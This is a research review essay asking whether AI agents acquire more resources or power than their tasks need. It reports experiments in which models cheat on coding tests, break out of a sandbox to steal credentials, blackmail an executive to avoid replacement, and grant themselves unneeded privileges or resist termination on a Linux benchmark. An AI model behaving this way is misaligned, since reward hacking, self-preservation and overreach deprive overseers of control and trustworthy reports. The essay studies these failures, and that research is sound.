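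The test used for idle processors applies here too. A prudent agent that acquires power as a precaution stops once getting more would take more resources than the precaution could ever save. Another commenter suggested that an agent might acquire too much power simply because power had so often worked before. That agent would be following an amortized heuristic, a shortcut learned from past cases and applied without working out each new one, and it would keep acquiring power for a while after the prudent agent had stopped. This could waste a lot of resources even if the agent didn't want power for its own sake.

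Turner predicted that agentic systems would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that outside their training they would seek power in ways that do not seem to belong to a larger plan. The commenter thought both were already true of language models. If so, the predictions would be poor tests of anything new. Turner meant them to cover systems built within three years. LessWrong's essay index *Power Seeking (AI)* dates his essay to 19 November 2024, so that period ends in November 2027.

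### When the reward function pays for the means

An agent can also become acquisitive by learning exactly what it was rewarded for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small example in which the confusion between means and ends is in the reward. In terms of the processor story, the example's three states are waiting for a job, holding the processors for it, and finishing it. The reward is 0 for each step of waiting, −1 for each step of holding processors, and M for finishing. At each step, an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε. Once the agent has the processors, it can keep holding them or finish the job, after which it returns to waiting.

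If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on waits an average of 100 steps, then spends one step holding and one finishing. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. The worst an agent could do is take the processors and hold them forever, which earns −1 per step.

Holding processors is unpleasant in itself but valuable for what comes next. If the value of waiting counts as 0, holding comes out at about 18.6, because a finished job is one step away, and finishing at about 19.8. Marklund and colleagues define a confused reward as a mixture of the true reward r and this value V:

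r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

With β = 0.1, the reward is 90% correct, and holding processors earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96. Finishing a job still earns about 19.98. An agent that completes its jobs collects (0.96 + 19.98) ÷ 102, or about 0.21 per step, while one that only holds the processors collects 0.96 per step. So the best policy under the confused reward is to hold the processors and never run the job, which is the worst policy under the true reward. With these numbers, any β above about 0.06 has this result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any confusion, however small, has the same effect once M is large enough and ε small enough.

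The trouble arises when a large payoff cannot come often and the agent can linger in a state on the way to it. Computing jobs often fit that description, because a job ends but a reservation for processors can continue indefinitely. Developers might introduce the confusion deliberately, by rewarding intermediate steps to speed up learning, or human raters might introduce it without noticing. A rater comparing two short clips of an agent may prefer the one where it ends up with the processors, expecting the job to follow. A common method of learning rewards from such choices assumes that raters judge only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows one step but raters also count what they expect to follow, the method learns V itself, apart from a constant, given enough comparisons.

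They did not train a language model, and they acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. But the example gives a plausible cause for the content claim, and this cause requires neither an ancestral environment nor odd generalisation. It also resembles what happens to people with money, who first value it because it leads to other things and may then keep working for it even when it doesn't. In people, the learner confuses means with ends, whereas in the example the confusion is already in the reward, so even an agent that learned perfectly would hoard.

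### What spread in two training experiments

An independent researcher tested whether a model that learned to seek power in one kind of situation would also seek it in others. The researcher had another model generate 6,000 examples of Machiavellian conduct in a workplace and removed those with openly malicious intent. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for writing code, on the remaining examples. This short round of further training adjusted only two of the model's 64 layers.

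The fine-tuned model then answered questions in five areas, including running an online gaming guild, dealing with oversight and shutdown, and dividing scarce resources. Another language model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 100, one for covert power-seeking and one for open misalignment, meaning malicious or illegal intent. The original model had scored low on both, but after fine-tuning, power-seeking averaged 54.43 and misalignment 46.35. The researcher concluded that a model can learn to seek power broadly without becoming broadly malicious.

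The spread to new areas is the more convincing half of that conclusion. The misalignment score of 46 is not low, and eight points is a small gap on a scale applied by another language model. Power-seeking scored below misalignment only in resource allocation, the area closest to acquisitiveness. Without that area, the averages were 56.5 for power-seeking and 44.8 for misalignment. If the five areas counted equally, the model scored only about 46 for power-seeking in resource allocation and about 53 for misalignment. The habits that carried over seem to have been more about office politics than about acquiring resources.

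The researcher also tried to isolate the change as a direction in the network's internal activity, by subtracting the original model's average activity from the fine-tuned model's. Adding this difference to the original model had little effect at its natural size. At three to five times that size, power-seeking scores rose sharply, and some answers began by discussing fairness and then drifted into advice on controlling the story people hear. This fits Turner's prediction that models are easy to steer towards power. A proper test would need a comparison, such as fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of generosity to see whether generosity spreads as easily.

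The model learned by imitating examples of scheming, and then answered questions about what it would do. Turner's argument concerns agents that discover in training that gaining power leads to reward. An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 is closer to this, although it rewarded cheating rather than gaining power. The researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents, 1% of which described ways to cheat on coding tasks, while the rest were ordinary text. One way to cheat is to make a test program exit early with the code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks where these cheats worked.

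The model learned to cheat, as expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that learning to trick the reward system could also lead to deception and sabotage, well beyond cheating on code. Two models Anthropic had released, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same evaluations.

None of this is acquisition, so the experiment bears on the persistence claim but not the content claim. It does count against the idea that a habit learned from reward must stay limited to the trick that was rewarded. The effect of the strict prompts also suggests that if a model is told not to cheat, cheats anyway and scores well, training may strengthen its disregard for instructions along with the trick. By the same reasoning, an agent that took spare processors with permission in training might learn a harmless habit,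 while one that took them against orders might learn to disregard orders.

### Wanting whatever counts as reward

People seek status through whatever those around them value, whether that is citations or baggy jeans. A model that had learned to want a high score would have a similar drive, because each new task is scored in its own way. A high score might mean passing tests on a coding task and earning revenue on a sales task. The aim stored in the weights would stay the same, and the model would learn from its context what counted as a high score. Of the things training might produce, this comes closest to a drive that can find new targets without any change to the weights.

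*Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, extends this idea to a family of motives. A reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a score. A more short-sighted model might want only the reinforcement of its present action. A third might want its own tendencies to influence how the AI behaves in deployment, even if that lowers its score now. Training could favour any of them because each is a simple goal that applies everywhere. The essay treats rote tricks, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, separately and suggests that they are probably less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and are coherent only in familiar circumstances.

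Seeking reward does not always mean seeking resources. Cursor's model learned to do less when doing less protected its score, and a reward-seeker would give up spare processors if the scoring penalised waste. A reward-seeker becomes acquisitive when access or resources would raise its score, or when it can reach the scoring system. How much it would take depends partly on what it treats as the current episode. Redwood Research points out that an agent scored after building one small piece of software has little time to seize anything, whereas an agent that treats its whole deployment as one episode has far more opportunity.

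A model that wants influence over later behaviour fits the definition of acquisitiveness most directly, because influence is part of that definition. It is also the hardest kind to catch. Developers can offer a model control of its own reward in a sealed environment. A reward-seeker that trusted the offer should accept, but a model that wanted to stay in use would decline. Redwood Research worries that developers who train away every visible reward-seeker may be left with models that hide their motives.

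It is much less clear what a reward-seeker would do when nobody is scoring its behavior. Redwood Research calls this ambiguous. The model might act as though it were still in training, in case it is, or developers might keep training it while it is in use. People don't face quite the same problem, because the brain produces reward signals wherever a person goes. A reward-seeking model has to work out what would count as reward, and in some situations nothing may count.

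*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic built in 2026 to be something like a reward-seeker. Its researchers gave a model the size of Claude Opus large-scale reinforcement learning on many real training tasks that it could cheat on. They consider the result a plausible picture of what training could produce at a company that made no serious effort to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sealed environment, stole credentials, and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

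The model stole credentials, a resource well beyond what any task required, to get an answer key and so a better score. The behaviour therefore looks like reward-seeking that carried over to a new setting and used new means. It gives less support to the idea that the model had learned to seek access for its own sake, since Tangermann does not mention it collecting credentials that led to no reward. The model also helped with requests about bioweapons and ransomware, so the damage from its training went beyond how it pursued scores. Like the 2025 experiment, this case shows what training can do when developers leave loopholes open.

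### Failures that point in no direction

A habit that breaks down in new settings might produce errors with no pattern to them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of what AI models get wrong is of this kind. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

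Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance across repeated attempts, which the researchers call incoherence. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

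Hard questions take longer to answer, so length and difficulty are easy to confuse. The Anthropic hot mess paper therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were still more incoherent. This controls for the question's difficulty, but the length may still be a result of the incoherence rather than its cause, because a confused model may take longer to answer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't provide enough evidence to establish the paper's conclusion.

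In a simpler test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error). The networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it. If agents are like this, an acquisitive agent might have a stable preference for resources and still be bad at keeping them.

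In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. The difference matters a good deal for acquisitiveness. Suppose a job needs four processors, and an agent reserves four on nine runs out of ten and forty on the tenth. On average it reserves 7.6, so its squared bias is 3.6², or about 13. Its average squared error is 36² ÷ 10, or about 130, which leaves about 117 for variance. Variance is therefore 90% of the error, which makes the agent 90% incoherent by the paper's measure, even though all its mistakes consist of taking too much.

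An occasional habit of hoarding would therefore look like noise in these figures, which would show a strong bias only if the model hoarded nearly every time. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what developers wanted. They say that where the two differ, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Training that rewards acquiring unneeded processors creates such a mismatch, so the paper is better evidence against models having stable goals by accident than against their learning goals from a bad reward.

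These results weaken one version of the human comparison. People can pursue money fairly consistently for forty years, but an agent whose choices become more scattered the longer it works seems unlikely to do so at present unless something keeps correcting it. Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter in the tests, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but it cannot undo an action the agent has already taken, such as spending money.

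### Power-seeking that cannot succeed

An agent can do damage without being coherent. Taylor (2026) observes in *Misguided power-seeking* that most accounts of AI seizing power assume a rational system that would try only if it had a reasonable chance of success. He thinks reinforcement learning and the characters models learn to enact could give models tendencies to seek power that serve no further purpose. Such a model might be excellent at a self-contained, checkable task like breaking into a computer, but poor at judging whether doing so would advance a larger plan. It could then competently carry out a dangerous step in a scheme that had no hope of working.

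A rational agent that cannot yet win has a reason to wait, but weakness would not restrain an agent acting on habit. Taylor therefore expects a period of vulnerability that begins before rational power-seeking becomes dangerous. His argument depends on models acquiring these tendencies. Experiments so far give clearer evidence that training can produce them than that normal training does.

An amortized heuristic for gaining access would closely fit his description. An agent that copies a password because passwords were useful in training has no plan for it and may have forgotten it by the next session, but the copy stays in a file where somebody else can find it. Taylor recommends paying more attention to controlling the options open to an AI system. For the invoice agent, that could mean providing only passwords that open the invoices and nothing else. This restriction would work equally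 well whether the agent was scheming, hoarding or confused.

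## Could AI acquisitiveness be copied from human writing?

An agent might take too much even if training never rewarded it for doing so, because the text it learned to predict is full of people and fictional machines that take too much. A base model that continues a story about a miser has to write what a miser would do. If some of this behaviour carries over to the agent with forty processors, its acquisitiveness resembles human greed because it was copied from human writing.

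Copying produces a different kind of resemblance from the ones that evolution and lifetime learning suggest. Sharks and dolphins have similar outlines because both evolved to swim fast, whereas a plaster cast of a dolphin has that outline because it was moulded from one. Someone who knows dolphins can predict much about the cast, including the fin on its back, but the cast won't respond to cold water by growing more blubber, as a living dolphin might.

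The comparisons with evolution and lifetime learning treat people and AI systems like the dolphin and the shark, which evolved similar shapes separately. They require something in training that plays the role of natural selection or the brain's reward signals. If AI acquisitiveness is copied from human writing, it needs no such counterpart, so the lack of a hypothalamus, a serious problem for those comparisons, is no obstacle. Human behaviour would then be good evidence about AI behaviour, but the way a human drive attaches to a new object would tell us little about how a model's behaviour extends to one.

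A model that copies human drives from text also copies the text's distortions. Hsee's participants earned far more chocolate than they had predicted they would eat. A model trained on people's accounts of themselves might reproduce the modest prediction instead of the excessive earning. Novelists, on the other hand, find misers more interesting than people content with their savings, so a model could also learn a level of greed that few real people have.

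### From many characters to one assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how an AI agent could acquire a trait copied from human writing. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate the people and characters in its training text. In one story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Completing this story requires some grasp of ambition. Later training refines one character, the assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

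On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a careful assistant and 10% to a greedy one. The careful assistant would take spare processors without asking on 20% of jobs, and the greedy one would on 80%. Developers then reward a response that takes spare processors without asking. If training works like updating on evidence, the probability of the greedy assistant rises to 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. A second rewarded response of the same kind raises it to 64%. The greedy assistant may also pad its expenses and read other people's email, so the model becomes more likely to do those things too, even though nobody rewarded them.

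This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. It would also explain why the effect disappears when the training prompts openly request insecure code. A careful assistant would comply with that request as readily as a malicious one, so the example is no longer evidence about character, and the shares stay at 90% and 10%. The same account fits the fine-tuning experiment, in which Machiavellian conduct spread from the office to gaming guilds.

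Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which one pattern of activity strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. But Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to say that later training only reweights existing characters, because trained models also contain a few internal features that their base models lack.

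Context can still lead a model to take on a different character after training. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. A machine that tries to make endless paperclips is a stock figure in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. This is a very clear case of copied acquisitiveness, although the researchers' opening all but required the model to name a secret goal, and the model only talked about making paperclips.

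### Changing what models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, to test whether such writing affects what models do. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

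Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. The bad action, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, would serve many different goals. The table shows how often each model chose it.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the artificial documents | Scenarios from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
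| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may reflect confusion as much as any leaning towards misconduct. The good examples had a much clearer effect, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that what people write about machines contributes to bad choices. The 31% that remained could come from writing about people, guesswork, or text the filter missed.

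Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in conversation. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. So training a model on text about greed doesn't necessarily make it greedy, and may even help developers train it not to be.

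These were small models answering one question at a time, and the scenarios mixed resource acquisition with deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance. The percentages show that text about AI can change a model's choices, but they don't measure acquisitiveness on its own.

Researchers disagree about how early the text has to appear. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments, written to reflect a chosen set of values, into about 10% of the training documents. In their larger model (3 billion weights), comments inserted from the start of training improved choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than the same comments inserted at the end. If they are right, greedy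 characters that appear throughout the pretraining text could be hard to displace later. They also found that the benefits shrank when the later conversations did not match the character in the comments, so a character in the text has its full effect only if it is also attached to the assistant.

### The blackmail test

The best-known case of possible copying comes from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. Claude worked as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. This was acquisitive in the sense that Claude tried to keep its position, though it gathered nothing new.

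In a report reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic found some willingness to behave this way in models from every major developer it tested. It attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

Boudry reads the test differently in his essay for Human Progress. Language models are very good at continuing stories, and the story in this test pointed towards blackmail throughout. The emails presented Alex's replacement as a kind of death, and sympathetic colleagues mourned Alex like a friend facing execution. Boudry quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a romance novel would produce romance in the same way. On this reading, the test shows what usually happens in thrillers, not that Claude has a lasting wish to survive.

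Even if that is right, an agent's performance has real effects. An actor playing a blackmailer doesn't send real threats, but an agent's output can go straight to an email server, and a threat harms the recipient just as much when the sender is playing a role. Boudry accepts that role-play can work just like deception. His reading mainly changes where to expect trouble, which is wherever real events resemble a familiar plot, as office affairs and redundancies can.

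Anthropic's later research partly supports him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had encouraged the blackmail. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations in which it had no tools. When given tools and put in a dramatic situation, the model seems to have reverted to behaving like the AI systems in its pretraining text. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

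Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Anthropic said in a public statement that the original source of the blackmail behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

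That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its origin. The kinds of training that worked offer a better clue. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the AI's values reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised a person about an ethical dilemma worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the test. Those conversations didn't present a new version of a story about AI misconduct, so they more likely changed Claude's character than its response to one story.

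The blackmailing models also gave reasons. One wrote that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve American interests, its main goal, once decommissioned. Instrumental convergence predicts this reasoning, but a scheming computer in a film would also say it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that AI systems caught seeking power have mostly done so for goals people can recognise, while shifting between recognisable characters, or to finish a task. He allows that in some of these cases a means, such as survival, might instead have become an end. The transcripts alone can't show which explanation is right.

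### Desperation without a body

A model that copies people may also copy how their moods affect what they do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion, such as desperation, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction of activity for that emotion. Adding that direction to the model's activity while it works is called steering.

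To test whether these directions affected the model's preferences, they asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

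Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that in the blackmail test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering the model towards desperation or suppressing nervousness raised that rate, and steering it towards calm lowered it. Moderate anger also raised the rate, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, steering towards desperation increased cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning sounded calm.

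These effects resemble what happened to the rats that suddenly wanted the salty lever, because in both cases a change of internal state altered what was attractive without any new learning. In one of Anthropic's examples, the desperation pattern became active during a long coding session when the model detected that it was using up its token budget. A deployed model has no metabolism, but it may have copied how people react when they are running out of something. Anthropic does not report that the model then tried to obtain more tokens.

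But salt hunger lasts until the rat's sodium recovers, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent internal mood in the model. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including a fictional character's, though the model can look back at earlier text to keep track of a situation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) disputes that the patterns represent emotions. Stories about desperate people also describe tight constraints and few options, so the desperation pattern might encode that kind of situation instead. Either way, the model would act differently when it read that resources were short, so the practical result for acquisitiveness would be similar.

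### What copying predicts

If an AI's acquisitiveness is copied from human writing, it should vary with the character and the story. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under names other than its own. An agent cast as an ambitious trader should likewise keep more idle processors than one cast as a frugal caretaker. If both kept the same number, a disposition that does not depend on character, like a rat's craving for salt, would be more likely. However, "frugal" is partly an instruction to keep less, a problem that changing only the agent's name would avoid.

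Copying could also produce behavior that looks like retargeting. Human writing describes people who coveted tulip bulbs, railway shares and followers, each of which was once new. A model that has learned this pattern could predict that a greedy character would covet whatever is scarce in the story, including a company's internal credits. It would then pursue a new object because people in its training text had pursued other new objects, even though no reward had made this one attractive.

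A faithful copy of human writing should include human limits. People in books finish meals, retire, feel ashamed and give money away, and the text also contains the restraint that Byrnes traces to a wish for approval. But a model might apply wanting to new objects more readily than it applies being satisfied. Many people have written about wanting more of almost anything, but hardly anyone has written about having enough processors. Fullness did not stop Hsee's participants from earning chocolate, and a copied sense of "enough" could similarly fail to stop a model from acquiring something unfamiliar. None of these experiments measured when a model stops acquiring.

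### What reinforcement learning does to the copy

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a character would do, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) analyses a common version, in which an automatic check gives an attempt z the score V(z), equal to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point, π_ref. The best policy is then

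π*(z) ∝ π_ref(z) · e^(V(z)/β)

The training makes every correct attempt more likely by the same factor, whatever style of reasoning produced it. But if some styles succeed more often than others, the training also makes those styles more common.

The same arithmetic applies to characters. Suppose a grasping character produces 10% of attempts and succeeds on 80% of them because it takes spare processors, while a careful one produces the other 90% and succeeds on 60%. If β is very small, almost all surviving attempts are correct, and the grasping character's share rises only slightly, to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%. But if the shift carries over to new tasks with the same success rates, and each round starts from the result of the last, the share reaches about 66% after ten rounds. The share stays at 10% if both characters succeed equally often, and falls if waste makes the grasping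 character succeed less often than the careful one.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that human writing associates greedy strategy with "dark" personality traits, so rewarding a model for greed may also strengthen those traits, even if the reward never directly favoured them. This could explain why Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive. The essay suggests weakening the association, for instance by training on documents in which competitive people have good motives, so that a model can learn to compete without becoming generally ruthless.

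Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's imitation of characters from human writing. *PerMix-RLVR* links training on checkable answers with steadier performance when a prompt assigns the model a persona. Judges also found one model trained this way less convincing as a kindergartener than a comparable model without the training. An agent with a lot of this training might behave more consistently from story to story. Blackmail plots would then influence it less, but a prompt would also be less able to restrain it by assigning it a character.

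Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training models on their documents lasted through some later reinforcement learning, and that the models continued to improve during it. But the reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result does not show what would happen if the tasks rewarded hoarding. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence against the possibility that training for other abilities contributed to the original blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the training encourages it.

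Researchers do not yet know whether reinforcement learning could replace the copied character altogether. AlphaZero learned Go from random starting weights, with no human characters to draw on, so training on results can create goal-directed behaviour by itself. Marks and colleagues expect language models to adapt the characters they already have, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They say that these characters remained a good guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when training after pretraining grew substantially. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* expresses less confidence, because developers of the leading reasoning models now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, or more.

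An experiment by Marks and colleagues hints that trained preferences can extend beyond the assistant character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly avoids. When the model continued the user's message, the coin selected the preferred task 88% of the time and the avoided task 1% of the time. The base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances across many versions of the experiment. The assistant's traits may have carried over into the user's lines, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

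Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. An agent rewarded for revenue might learn to play a charming salesman with one customer and a stern lawyer with another, depending on which earns more. Neither character would have to be greedy, and the mechanism choosing between them would not be copied from a human, so it would not inherit a human sense of when to stop. Marks and colleagues expect the mechanism's goal to be easy to predict from its training, so the reward function would be a better guide to it than human psychology.

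## What do AI agents do when they could take more than a task needs?

An agent that keeps forty processors for a job that needs four might have a lasting taste for resources, as some people have for money. It might instead have a habit left over from training, be playing a greedy character copied from human writing, or have worked out that the spares are useful. All four explanations account for the extra processors equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when its circumstances change.

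| Explanation | The agent already has plenty | The resource becomes worthless | A new resource does the old one's job | The agent gets a different name or story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-like disposition | Keeps taking | Keeps taking, at least for a while | Takes the new resource | Little change |
| Trained habit | Keeps taking if the setting resembles training | Keeps taking if the setting resembles training | Takes it only if it resembles the old one | Little change |
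| Copied character | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Takes it if the character would | Large change |
| Instrumental calculation | Stops | Stops | Takes it if it is useful | Little change, unless the goal changes |

A drive-like disposition should also persist when the instructions change. The explanations can combine, since a habit might set a goal that the agent then plans to reach. To tell them apart, researchers need to vary several circumstances, and each of the main studies so far has varied only one or two.

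### Power-seeking on a Linux computer

*SysAdmin*, a benchmark that puts language models in charge of a Linux computer, comes closest to directly measuring whether agents take more than a task needs. Azarm and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It could see its test results and the names of the remaining tasks.

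Models had opportunities to take various things beyond what their tasks needed. For instance, a model asked to create an account that could only read log files might also give itself permanent administrator rights. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the transcripts for five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment without permission, and concealment.

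The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%. Two human annotators reviewed those 51 and rejected 11 as harmless. Azarm and colleagues then corrected the rate with a standard formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p = 0.0182 is the share of tasks the judge flagged, q₀ = 0.996 is the share of harmless tasks it cleared, and q₁ = 1 is the share of real cases it caught. The corrected rate θ is therefore about 1.4%, or 40 tasks in 2,800. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate, 0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 5.6%. No other model exceeded 1.6%.

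Resource acquisition contributed little to these figures. The models' average score for it was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.024 for modifying the environment. On this evidence, the agent with forty processors would be unusual.

The rates could be too low, because Azarm and colleagues used q₁ = 1, which means they assumed that the judge missed no cases among the 2,749 tasks it cleared. Annotators checked 51 of those tasks, chosen at random, then some more, and found no missed cases. But even if 5.7% of the cleared tasks had involved power-seeking, a random sample of 51 would have contained none of them about one time in twenty. The extra checks reduce that uncertainty, but how much depends on how many there were.

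Azarm and colleagues also checked that the judge could recognise power-seeking. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond its assignments and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge catches blatant cases, but a few unnecessary processors would be harder to spot. The researchers had also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator commands where using them is standard practice, which avoids false alarms but could hide a mild habit of taking more access than necessary.

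### Three models, three explanations

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score came from confusion. After finishing a task, it often started on the next one in the queue, guessing the instructions from the task's name. In one run it fixed some broken scripts, as instructed, and then invented a log-analysis job that gained it nothing it could use later.

An agent could take more than a task needs because training has given it a habit of continuing to act. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent learning from a recorded demonstration of someone putting a book on a shelf. The agent can predict the recorded action by checking what the task requires or by continuing the sequence of actions so far. Both methods fit the recording, but only checking the task would make the agent stop when the task is over. The paper also found that models generally act more often when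 the context suggests a concrete next step. A queue of named tasks suggests several such steps.

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like a calculating agent. Half of the runs included the warning that a pass rate below 70% would lead to termination. Opus often checked its pass rate and, when it was below 70%, tried to repair tasks it had already failed. It did this much more often with the warning, and openly gave the reason ("I'm at 69%"). An agent with a taste for high scores would have kept improving them above 70% and without the warning. But fiction often features machines struggling to avoid termination, so copying could also explain the behaviour.

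Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a difficult task after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks, but it never opened the test files, so its cheating rate was 0%. This is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that stops early has fewer opportunities to take anything. Across all models, the judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This could be due to greater need on hard tasks or to Gemini's tendency to become confused in long ones.

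Some apparent reluctance to give up a task was probably caution. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task, with a code mentioned in the original instructions. Opus rejected 60–70% of these alerts, mostly on the grounds that an intruder might have stolen the code. It replied that the alert had come in a user message rather than a system message, but the researchers could not send Claude system messages mid-conversation. They recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking.

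The comparison between conditions might have distinguished a lasting disposition from a response to pressure, but it had too few cases. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks when the prompt contained neither a threat nor a warning about cheating, and 7 of 700 when it contained only the threat. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 1% and 2% would require about 2,300 tasks in each condition.

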